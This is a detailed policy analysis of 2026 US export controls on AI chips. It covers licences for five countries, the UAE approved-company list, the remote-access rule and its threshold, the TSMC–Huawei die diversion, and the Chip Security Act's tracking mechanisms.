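The rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. During that time, BIS required licences for AI chips only in countries where it had required them before January 2025 and for companies from restricted countries elsewhere, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). Exporters had to consult official guidance to find out which parts of the published regulations applied.

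In March 2026 press reports described a draft replacement that would again have sorted exports by size, with tiers at 1,000 and 200,000 chips. BIS did not adopt those tiers. Its November 2026 remote-access rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and introduced narrower requirements for particular countries and uses. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also abolished validated end-user status for data centres. The rule left the older programme for other kinds of company in place.

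### Licences for five countries

The November rule requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower standing in the export-control system.

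The four Southeast Asian countries became leading importers of AI chips as US controls on China tightened, and National Law Review describes their imports as far out of proportion to their economies. The imports do not show how many chips smugglers moved on to China, because Chinese companies could also rent chips in those countries, apparently lawfully, and data centres built for that trade would raise imports too. The data-centre end-use control, covered in the next section, deals with renting. Import figures also do little to explain why Brazil was included.

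BIS reviews applications for the five countries case by case, as it already does for some chips bound for China, such as Nvidia's H200. It considers the effect on US national security and foreign policy, the strength of the country's export controls, and how well the country cooperates with BIS on enforcement.

Recipients with headquarters in the United States, or an ultimate parent there, are exempt. The supplier must report each month's transactions by the first business day of the next month. According to National Law Review, it must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the final destination, any other end users, and the type, computing power, quantity and date of the shipment. BIS can use the reports to see where American companies are building and to look for unusual orders, but the required details do not cover the security of the data centre.

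An American hyperscaler can ship 50,000 chips to its data centre in Malaysia without a licence if its supplier files the reports, but a Malaysian university generally needs a licence for a single server. The Diffusion Rule would have allowed the university to buy about 1,700 chips a year without one.

### The United Arab Emirates list

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) moved the country into a group of mostly close US allies, effective 10 July 2026. BIS kept the licence requirement for AI chips but exempted deliveries in which the final recipient and all end users are on an approved list.

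The list covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors. It also includes two Emirati businesses, the Abu Dhabi AI group G42 and its cloud company, Core42. The other approved companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries. An American headquarters is enough to qualify a company in the five licence countries, but not in the UAE. CoreWeave and Anthropic, for instance, are not on the list. BIS also intends to look favourably on licence applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company.

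Little is public about what the approved companies agreed to do in return. The rule sets no security standard for their data centres and requires no inspections. Approval does not override BIS's other restrictions, so chips for a restricted-country company still need a licence. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) ties the approvals to the UAE's commitment to match its investments with spending on AI infrastructure in the United States. BIS also cited the Emirati government's commitment to prevent diversion, its export-control system and its military partnership with Washington. Some of these reasons concern money or alliances rather than the safety of the chips.

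Approval for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect. BIS expects them to become US companies by then or apply to keep their status, but the rule does not define a US company. Becoming one would presumably bring them further within the reach of American courts, but it would not by itself change the guards, staff or customers at their data centres.

Other companies can apply to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser, and considers the applicant's compliance record and US interests. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which helped review data centres under the 2024 programme, have no formal role in the decision. National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the process "undefined" and predicts that some private companies will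 gain little from the rule in the near term. Companies not on the list can still apply for ordinary licences, and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) reports that those applications start with a presumption of approval. An unlisted Emirati buyer may therefore get a licence more easily than a Singaporean buyer.

The American AI exports programme, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, also selects companies, but its purpose is to promote complete packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications. Groups of companies propose a package and say who would build, own and operate the data centres. The Commerce Department chooses which proposals should receive diplomatic help and access to federal finance. Selection does not clear an operator to receive chips, because it does not replace an export licence.

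| Scheme | Who is trusted | Evidence | Duties | How trust ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre validated end user, 2024 | Individual operators outside arms-embargoed countries | Customer list, security plans, compliance record, assurances from the host government | Inspections, access limits, half-yearly reports | Removal by the review committee; BIS abolished the status in 2026 |
| Universal validated end user, 2025 | Operators from the US and close allies | Headquarters and a security review | 75% and 7% limits, reports | Never enforced; abolished in 2026 |
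| National validated end user, 2025 | Operators from any country not under an arms embargo | The same security review | Specified sites, a cap on chips, reports | Never enforced; abolished in 2026 |
| Five-country exemption, 2026 | Any recipient with a US headquarters or ultimate parent | Headquarters | Monthly reports by the supplier | Loss of the US connection, or missing reports |
| UAE list, 2026 | UAE agencies, two Emirati companies and eight US ones | A decision by BIS; compliance record for new applicants | Existing end-use restrictions | A change to the list; automatic expiry for G42 and Core42 |

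### Headquarters as a test of security

It makes sense to treat American companies differently. US courts can order them to hand over records, and prosecutors can bring their executives to trial. The largest also depend on a steady supply of American chips and have a lot to lose from a smuggling scandal. An exporter can check in minutes where Amazon has its headquarters, whereas auditing a data centre could take months. If officials spend less time on low-risk companies, they can examine the others more carefully.

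These arguments mainly concern accountability after something has gone wrong, and they are weaker evidence that an operator will keep thieves out. An American company may rent space in a Malaysian building where a local firm employs the guards and controls the doors. The exemption depends on the recipient's headquarters or parent, so it could apply to chips in that building even if nobody has checked the site.

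The exemption also covers many companies besides the hyperscalers. A small American start-up qualifies on the same terms as Microsoft, even if it has no security team and little business to lose. The wording appears to include a US-headquartered company with a foreign parent, although other controls apply if that parent is in a restricted country. Monthly reports would help BIS notice an unfamiliar company with a large order, but they arrive after the transaction, and BIS cannot retrieve the chips.

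The location of an operator's headquarters is an even poorer guide to who uses its chips. An American operator can rent its Malaysian machines to a Chinese customer as easily as a Malaysian operator can. BIS seems to accept this, because, as WilmerHale notes, its control on data centres that serve restricted-country companies does not exempt American operators. An operator trusted to receive chips without a licence can therefore still need one because of its customers.

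The current rules have the opposite weakness for foreign operators. A Singaporean company that would have passed the 2024 review cannot earn an exemption from the new licence requirement by improving its security. It can describe its precautions in a licence application, but two of the three published considerations concern Singapore's government. This weakens the company's incentive to pay for better security, which supporters of approved operators had counted on.

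Other governments may also copy the nationality test. Some European definitions of a trusted cloud favour European ownership, partly because American courts have jurisdiction over American providers. That jurisdiction reassures the US government but worries European customers. Each government can reasonably prefer companies under its own law, but a company's nationality does not show how well its data centres are protected against theft.

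A better test would compare thefts, diversions and inspection failures at American and foreign operators of similar size. Without such figures, the location of a company's headquarters is reasonable evidence of its legal accountability but poor evidence of its security. The universal validated end-user scheme considered headquarters and required even American companies to pass a security review. Restoring that review would take officials and companies time, but BIS could limit it to the largest sites, where a theft or diversion would do the most damage.

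## The case for restricting remote access to chips

An operator that receives chips lawfully can rent them to a company that is not allowed to buy them. Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to buy 10,000 H100s. US officials would refuse the sale by default. Before November 2026, the company could instead rent 10,000 H100s from an operator in Malaysia, log in from Shenzhen, train a model and download the parameters, all without the chips leaving Malaysia.

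Supporters of the remote-access rule think remote access makes the limits on buying chips largely pointless. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Tang, 2026) reports that Republican congressman Michael Lawler told Congress that existing controls let China "access our tech through the cloud". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argues that the chips' computing power could help a hostile government develop weapons, carry out cyber-espionage or spread disinformation, and none of these uses requires the chips to be in that government's territory.

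Chips in overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, cited in CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that in August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies lawfully rented Nvidia chips abroad. The release of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had drawn attention to the practice.

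Egan and Heim preferred to monitor large Chinese customers because a provider can cut off a customer at any time. Supporters of a licence requirement can reply that cutting off access is too late once the customer has downloaded a finished model. A licence requirement lets officials decide before training starts whether to allow access.

### Why renting did not count as exporting

US export law controls goods, software and technology. A cloud provider keeps its chips and sends the customer nothing in those categories. For that reason, BIS guidance quoted by WilmerHale had advised cloud companies that "the service of providing computational capacity" fell outside the agency's regulations.

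BIS now says that an older control, section 744.23 of its regulations, already covered some of these arrangements. According to WilmerHale, BIS reads that section as requiring a licence when a restricted-country company is the real purchaser of the chips, or when it remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. On this reading, an exporter needed a licence to supply a site that rented 60% of its capacity to one Chinese company, but apparently not to supply one that rented 30% to each of three unrelated Chinese companies.

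BIS urges companies that broke the older rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past deployments contestable, and a company that relied on the cloud guidance has good reason to hesitate before reporting itself. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recommends taking legal advice first.

### The threshold

The new control, section 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer AI chips, or servers containing them, if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre that provides restricted-country companies with more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual ratings. The operator's nationality makes no difference. Companies from Iraq and Cambodia are also restricted, although nearly all the argument is about China.

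Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, but far fewer of Nvidia's newer B200s. A B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333

That is 42 servers with eight chips each. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* similarly puts the threshold at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Fewer chips will be needed to reach the threshold as chips get faster, unless BIS raises it. WilmerHale already considers the threshold low. It is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that a small buyer could have bought each year without a licence under the AI Diffusion Rule.

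The BIS threshold is based on TPP, which measures how fast chips can work, so it ignores how long a customer rents them. Egan and Heim's threshold counted the total number of operations. A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend exceeds the BIS threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years does not. At 40% utilisation, the second customer would perform nearly 400 times as many operations, more than GPT-4's training required. A speed threshold is easier to apply, though, because a supplier can count chips at the time of sale without predicting how long each customer will rent them.

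### Linked sites and indirect customers

An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a cluster between two buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power that restricted-country companies can use across "linked data centers". According to Morrison Foerster, these are sites networked, even if only by a digital link, to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole.

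A Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators without any of them crossing the threshold. The chips would be too scattered to train one large model easily, but the company could use them to run finished models or smaller experiments. If the company joined the sites itself, BIS might treat them as linked. BIS can also tell a supplier that a particular shipment needs a licence.

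The control extends to intermediaries. Katten explains that it applies when a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a company from a restricted country, takes part in training them or provides models to that company. A French AI laboratory that trains a model for a client in Beijing could therefore create a licence requirement for its data centre's suppliers. The scope of "provides models" is unclear. It could cover a developer that sells a finished model to a Chinese client, and perhaps one that only lets the client query a model over the internet.

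### Changes after delivery

Operators often change customers after their chips arrive. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a transfer within the country, which needs its authorisation even if nobody has moved or sold the hardware. Whoever has the chips at the time must get that authorisation, including an operator that bought them second-hand and never dealt with the original exporter. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement in writing.

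Chips built into foreign servers remain under US control. The de minimis rule can exempt foreign products with only a small share of controlled American parts from US export regulations, but a company cannot use it for a shipment if it knows the chips will serve a prohibited purpose.

### What suppliers must find out

A control that depends on the supplier's knowledge could reward suppliers for asking no questions. BIS has tried to prevent this. National Law Review reports that BIS expects suppliers to get and keep records of a foreign data centre's customer checks, including whether people or companies in restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control the customers. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the problem before shipping.

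This gives both companies a reason not to stay silent. It is less effective against a customer that lies convincingly, since a data centre may pass on the lie in good faith.

### Existing customers and licence decisions

A data centre that already provided significant computing power to restricted-country companies before the rule's publication must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026. Applying by then is not enough, so whether the operator meets the deadline depends partly on how quickly BIS processes its application.

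An operator that misses the deadline may "face future export restrictions", but this threat matters much less to an operator that already has all the chips it wants. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not said which prohibition these licences would lift. A&O Shearman notes that BIS has not defined a "significant volume" of computing either, though the 12 million TPP threshold is the natural reading.

BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption for or against approval, but it would normally presume denial if the Shenzhen company tried to buy the same chips. The rule therefore leaves renting less restricted than buying, though the difference is smaller than before. Supporters who want identical limits have reason to be disappointed, but officials can approve a harmless rental without weakening the restriction on sales.

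### The exemption for recommendation systems

Chips that serve only a commercial recommender system are exempt. BIS defines this as a system designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, such as the software that chooses the next video on a social media site. Any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify. The supplier must also tell BIS who the customer is, how much computing power it receives and how the supplier checked it.

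BIS considers recommendation systems less dangerous than advanced AI models, but both can run on the same chips, and a customer could use them to train an advanced model at night. The provider generally cannot see which model is running, so the exemption relies heavily on the customer telling the truth.

BIS's explanation is also confusing. Katten notes that in one passage of the preamble BIS gives operators that serve recommender systems 90 days before they need a licence, which seems to contradict the exemption. Katten advises companies to confirm that the exemption is available before they rely on it.

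### An operator with two sites and three customers

Suppose a Japanese operator has data centres in Osaka and Tokyo, linked by software that moves work between them. Three of its customers have connections to China.

| Customer | H100s in Osaka | H100s in Tokyo | Aggregate TPP | Why the rule matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen group | 400 | 300 | 11.1 million | Its ultimate parent is in China |
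| French laboratory training a model for a Beijing client | 0 | 200 | 3.2 million | It gives the client indirect access |
| Japanese arm of a Chinese online shop | 1,000 | 0 | 15.8 million | It only ranks products, so it can be exempt |

If BIS leaves the exempt shop out of the count, the operator provides 6.3 million TPP in Osaka and 7.9 million in Tokyo. Neither site alone would cross the threshold, but their combined 14.2 million would.

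Whether the operator needs a licence depends on how BIS counts customers. WilmerHale describes the calculation as covering the access that restricted-country companies receive, which suggests a single total for all of them. Katten describes the threshold in terms of one company and recommends tracking each customer group separately. On Katten's wording, the operator needs no licence, because its largest non-exempt customer has 11.1 million TPP. A cautious operator would use the combined figure until BIS clarifies the rule.

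The operator could also disconnect the two sites. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted-country customers. All three customers could then keep the same chips, but the operator would have less flexibility to share work between the sites.

Suppose the online shop starts using its 1,000 chips to write product descriptions. It loses the exemption, and its chips alone exceed the threshold. The operator needs BIS's authorisation for the change even though the machines and the customer are the same. The operator may not learn of the change unless the shop reports it, so it would want a contract that requires notice and lets it suspend the service.

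If the operator later orders 500 more H100s, its supplier will ask about these customers. The operator might refuse to answer because its contracts require confidentiality. The supplier would then have to resolve the presumption of a prohibited use before delivering the chips.

### Renting inside the United States

The Shenzhen company may still be able to rent its 10,000 H100s in Virginia, because the control appears not to cover capacity inside the United States. Section 744.24 applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a delivery from an American supplier to an American data centre is none of these. WilmerHale describes the licence requirement as covering hardware sent to "any foreign country". Some other law firms describe it as covering data centres anywhere in the world, but that description does not make a domestic sale an export.

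A customer who rents chips in Virginia can download a finished model as easily as one who rents them in Malaysia, although the American rental may be less worrying because the operator is subject to American courts. The Commerce Department does not appear to have completed its 2024 proposal for identity checks on foreign customers, so a Malaysian operator may face more questions about a Chinese customer than an American operator would.

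### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS gets its main powers over exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Remote Access Security Act, Lawler's bill, would amend that law so that BIS could control remote access as well as exports. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not acted by early December. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

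BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, according to WilmerHale. It then issued the remote-access rule without them. Opponents can cite this, along with the old cloud guidance, to argue that the 2018 law didn't cover rented computing, since BIS would otherwise have had little reason to ask Congress to change it.

BIS responds that the new control is "a logical extension of existing controls". BIS has long been able to make an export conditional on how the recipient will use the goods, and section 744.24 sets such a condition for chips. An agency can also support a bill to remove doubt about a power it believes it already has.

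This defence is most persuasive when a supplier is about to ship chips to a data centre that it knows will serve a restricted company, because BIS is then regulating an export of goods. It is weaker when a foreign operator has owned the chips for years and accepts a new customer. The only new event is then the sale of a service, which the old guidance placed outside the regulations, and BIS has to treat that sale as a transfer of the hardware. WilmerHale doubts whether existing law supports every part of the rule. Many suppliers will probably comply anyway, because they depend on BIS for other licences.

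The bill would give BIS a firmer legal basis for controlling remote access and could also let it regulate rentals inside the United States. BIS would still have to decide which customers and how much computing to cover. Congress would have to define remote access carefully, since renting a thousand chips and asking a chatbot a question both involve using distant hardware. Too broad a definition could bring ordinary online services under export control, while one limited to direct access to the machines could miss a provider that trains a model on the customer's behalf.

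The rule's origins have added to the uncertainty. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes this as evidence of disagreement within the government. The officials who have to enforce the rule may not fully support it, although its origins do not make it unlawful.

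The timing was political too. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days earlier, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy over Huang, according to VOA.

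### First reactions

China's foreign ministry called the measures "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of applying its laws beyond its borders, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Both ministries complained that the rule went against understandings between the two governments. President Trump left for Asia on the day BIS released the rule, expecting to meet President Xi. Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, said the rule could give Washington new leverage in negotiations, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. If so, the two governments might negotiate changes to the rule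 before operators know how BIS will enforce it.

Singapore and Malaysia, which also face the rule's separate country-based licences, were more cooperative. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, reports that Singapore's government defended the country as a "trusted international business hub". Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to help with American checks and said his government tracked how data centres in Singapore used their chips. Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but it promised action against businesses that use the country to evade them. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said data-centre operators should comply, although he was unsure how the rule would affect their financing.

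Operators with many Chinese customers have the most to lose. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore, told CNA that he expected new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months. Lenders may also withhold money until they know when the chips will arrive. Hendrichs thought the rule would affect local companies that rent from American clouds less than those that want to own chips, so it could push some business towards the largest American providers.

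Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, expected delays in training its next models. Its president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba warned that the rule might affect its plans for data centres abroad. Moonshot AI feared that the time between its major models could grow from six months to more than a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, ByteDance shift AI chip spending to Chinese alternatives*, relaying an early December Reuters report. These statements are evidence that Chinese developers valued rented chips highly. They cannot show the rule's effect, because the companies made them within about two weeks of its release, before the deadline for existing services.

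Hindustan Times also reports that Z.AI, another Chinese developer, was behind schedule on its next flagship model. Training and testing a model takes months, so a two-week-old rule probably explains only part of that delay.

Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027, but is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia hardware to Chinese suppliers. Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting spending to Chinese suppliers, although Chinese factories are struggling to meet demand. None of the three has settled on an amount, because they are waiting to see how strictly the US government enforces the rule.

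BIS does not appear to have amended the rule by early December 2026. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and will then have about four weeks to clarify the threshold and the recommender exemption before existing services need licences.

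## The case for recording each chip from design to buyer

The remote-access rule also applies to later owners of a chip, so officials can enforce it fully only if they know who those owners are. A provenance record for each chip would identify them. Investigators who found a smuggled server could also use the records to work out who had sold it, and inspectors could use them to check whether a data centre still had all the chips it had bought.

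Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, argues that if Amazon can track any parcel, AI chips should have at least as good a chain of custody, according to 3DTested's *US senators want to suspend Nvidia AI chip export licenses to China*. But Amazon's tracking ends at delivery, after which a chip can change hands several times.

### What the record would hold

Much of the information already exists, but it is spread among companies that have little reason to combine it.

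| Question | Entry | What exists | What is proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed the chip? | Designer and its ultimate parent | US lists of approved designers | Use of the same lists |
| Who made and packaged it? | Foundry, packager, transistor count | Factory records; quarterly reports to BIS on some designers | A duty to give Commerce this information on request |
| Which chip is it? | Serial number or cryptographic key | Both, on leading AI chips | Use of either in a government record |
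| Who bought it? | Buyer, its parent and the end user | Invoices, licence files, monthly reports for five countries | A duty to give Commerce this information on request |
| Who holds it now? | Current user and location | The holder's own inventory | A Commerce Department record of both |

A serial number is enough to match an invoice to a machine in a rack only if everyone is honest, because labels are easy to move. In one US smuggling case, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and attach labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

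A cryptographic identity is much harder to move to another chip. During manufacture, the chip gets a secret number called a private key, and the designer keeps a matching public key. To check the chip, an inspector sends it a random number. The chip signs it with the private key, and the inspector verifies the signature with the public key. A counterfeit chip cannot produce the signature, and an old signature cannot be reused because the random number changes each time. Nvidia's H100 has such a key. The signature proves which chip answered, but not who owns it or, without further checks, where it is.

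An ownership registry would link each chip's identity to a company, as a land registry links a plot to its owner. The US government does not appear to have such a registry for AI chips. The monthly reports on shipments to the five licence countries apparently do not include serial numbers.

A registry is out of date after the first unreported sale. US rules already require permission for some resales, but sellers have no general duty to report the others. A French operator could probably sell used H100s to a German one without telling BIS. A complete registry would need a rule that every resale be reported, ideally with both parties confirming it. It would also need to cover chips that owners scrap or send away for repair.

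### How chips made at TSMC reached Huawei

A record can also be false from its first entry. Since 2020, US controls have barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, found that Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip contained a die (the bare piece of silicon inside a packaged chip) made by TSMC. The die matched a design that TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining machines. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei.

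Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, reported in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. He attributed the figure to government officials. Lennart Heim, co-author of the customer-check proposals, later estimated nearly three million. "More than two million" is safer because both accounts support it, but it is not a published count. Huawei's later 910C chip uses two dies, so two million dies would make a million 910Cs, minus any spoiled in packaging.

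TSMC had the customer's name, address and design, but apparently did not know who the chips were for. A registry that recorded ownership only from the finished chip onward would have started too late to help.

### The presumption about advanced chips

The foundry due-diligence rule of January 2025 addresses this kind of deception. The Bureau of Industry and Security had previously told foundries to be suspicious of any chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. It later found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed its performance limits. Foundries had trouble checking customers' claims, because contracts could forbid them to analyse a design file and performance is hard to judge from the file. A customer could also order a modest-looking die and have another company package it into something much more powerful.

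BIS now presumes that any logic chip (one that calculates rather than stores data) made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a controlled AI chip. The presumption applies when a foundry or packager exports the chip, mainly to a designer or another packager. Unless the exporter can rebut it, the exporter must follow all the rules for AI chips. Phone and laptop processors are also made with these processes, so BIS had to provide ways to rebut the presumption.

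A foundry can rebut the presumption by showing that the designer is on a US government list or meets certain conditions. It can also do the packaging itself, outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, and attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. If the product has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. An approved packager can make the same attestation. BIS initially approved 24 packagers, including Amkor, ASE and TSMC.

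BIS estimates the number of transistors on a die from its area:

transistors on a die = transistors per square millimetre × area in square millimetres

Suppose a process fits 90 million transistors on a square millimetre and a customer orders a die of 300 square millimetres. The die has about 27 billion transistors, well below the old warning level and just under the new limit. If the customer's packager puts two of them together, the product has 54 billion, compared with 80 billion in an H100. The 2025 rule requires the foundry or an approved packager to count the transistors on every die in the finished package, so the product fails the test.

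### Approved and authorised designers

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Google's parent Alphabet and Boeing. Officials from several departments consider an applicant's compliance record, ownership, and ability to prevent misuse and diversion, and they can require a site visit. Companies from restricted countries cannot apply.

An authorised designer has not gone through this examination. It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or one of a group of mostly allied countries, and have no location or ultimate parent in a restricted country. It must also give information about itself and its chips to the foundry, which reports to BIS every quarter.

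The foundry fills in a vetting form for each authorised designer. Warning signs include a buyer that seems to be overpaying and a freight company listed as the final destination. The report gives product names, model numbers where known, and quantities, so BIS can see if a small designer suddenly orders 100,000 chips, but it cannot use the report to trace an individual chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant authorisation to be temporary. It first planned that, from 13 April 2026, only companies that had applied for approval would stay authorised, and only for 180 days after applying. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026, partly to give officials more time to process applications. A company that applies on the last day can remain authorised until 29 June 2027. BIS expected the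 extension to add about 20 approved designers.

In November 2026 BIS narrowed the ways to rebut the presumption for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorised. Morrison Foerster notes that which ways are affected depends on where the designer is located or its ultimate parent is headquartered. For some designers, a low transistor count may therefore no longer be enough to rebut the presumption.

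The 2025 rule would probably have stopped an order like Sophgo's. Sophgo has its headquarters in China, so it could not have been authorised, and TSMC or an approved packager would have had to count the transistors in the finished product. The rule does much less to control chips from honest designers. Nvidia is approved, so its designs pass easily, and the foundry has no duty to track a finished H100 through a distributor and two resellers.

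### How the Chip Security Act changed

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the bill would have given Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on exported AI chips, and licence holders would have had to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place. PolicyRisk says the bill would also have let Commerce verify who owned each chip and keep a record of its location and user.

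The *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Huizenga, 2025) defined a chip security mechanism as any physical security mechanism or any that used software, firmware or hardware. A later draft, filed with the House Rules Committee in July 2025, gave companies more choice by listing audits and company certifications as mechanisms. Another, submitted in August (House Rules Committee, 2025), extended the deadline to a year.

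The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, said a country that exported advanced chips needed confidence that they would not end up with the Chinese military (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

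The committee's bill would also require anyone who produced, sold or transferred advanced AI chips to give Commerce information when asked, even if they needed no export licence. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expected companies to have this information readily available. It put the government's cost at $12 million up to 2031, enough for ten more employees at BIS. These employees would write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports for Congress. Their listed tasks do not include running a registry of every exported chip, which would presumably cost more.

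### The June 2026 text

Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a fuller version for the House defence bill in June. Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, and vary them by region and company:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another company that Commerce considers reliable;
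- location checks in which a chip exchanges signals with a trusted server, using software or firmware;
- other methods that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

To rely on attestations, an American company would have to show that it had continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This is stricter than the headquarters test for the five licence countries, but a hyperscaler could comply without adding anything to its chips. The June text would not require tagging every chip that leaves the United States, although Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who backs the Act, has described it that way.

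Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an operator could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. She claims no legal expertise, but her objection is sound. Commerce could require surprise audits, but the Act would not oblige it to.

Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long. Under the June text, Commerce would have 210 days to report to Congress on which mechanisms it planned to use, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to issue a final rule. If the president signed the Act in late December 2026, those deadlines would fall in July, September and December 2027. Commerce would then have until the end of 2028 to assess stronger mechanisms, and up to two more years to require them. Commerce could act before any of these deadlines.

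The June text weakened the duty to report diversion. The final rule "may include" a requirement to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after allowing time for repairs, but Commerce could leave this out. If the rule did include it, a broken or unresponsive tracker could be enough to trigger a report, whereas the 2025 text required a report only on credible information that something was wrong. Commerce could also choose to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

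Huizenga included several protections for industry. Nothing in the June text would direct Commerce to require kill switches (which can disable a chip remotely), geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This provision limits only what the Act requires of Commerce and expressly preserves its other enforcement powers, so it is narrower than a ban. The requirements would not apply to chips inside the United States, and Commerce could waive them if they burdened American competitiveness too much and certain other conditions were met. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and the figures behind its decision.

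Foreign buyers could get easier access to chips in return. Commerce would have to tell Congress whether countries could receive chips on easier terms if the chips had security mechanisms. A good record could then replace some country restrictions, which is the most attractive part of the case for an honest operator in Malaysia or Singapore.

### Its place in the defence bill

Members of Congress often attach other measures to the defence bill because it has passed every year for half a century. On 4 December 2026 Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills in it. Her sources said the three bills had changed very little in the negotiations. Congress does not appear to have published the final text by early December, and both chambers still had to pass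 the defence bill.

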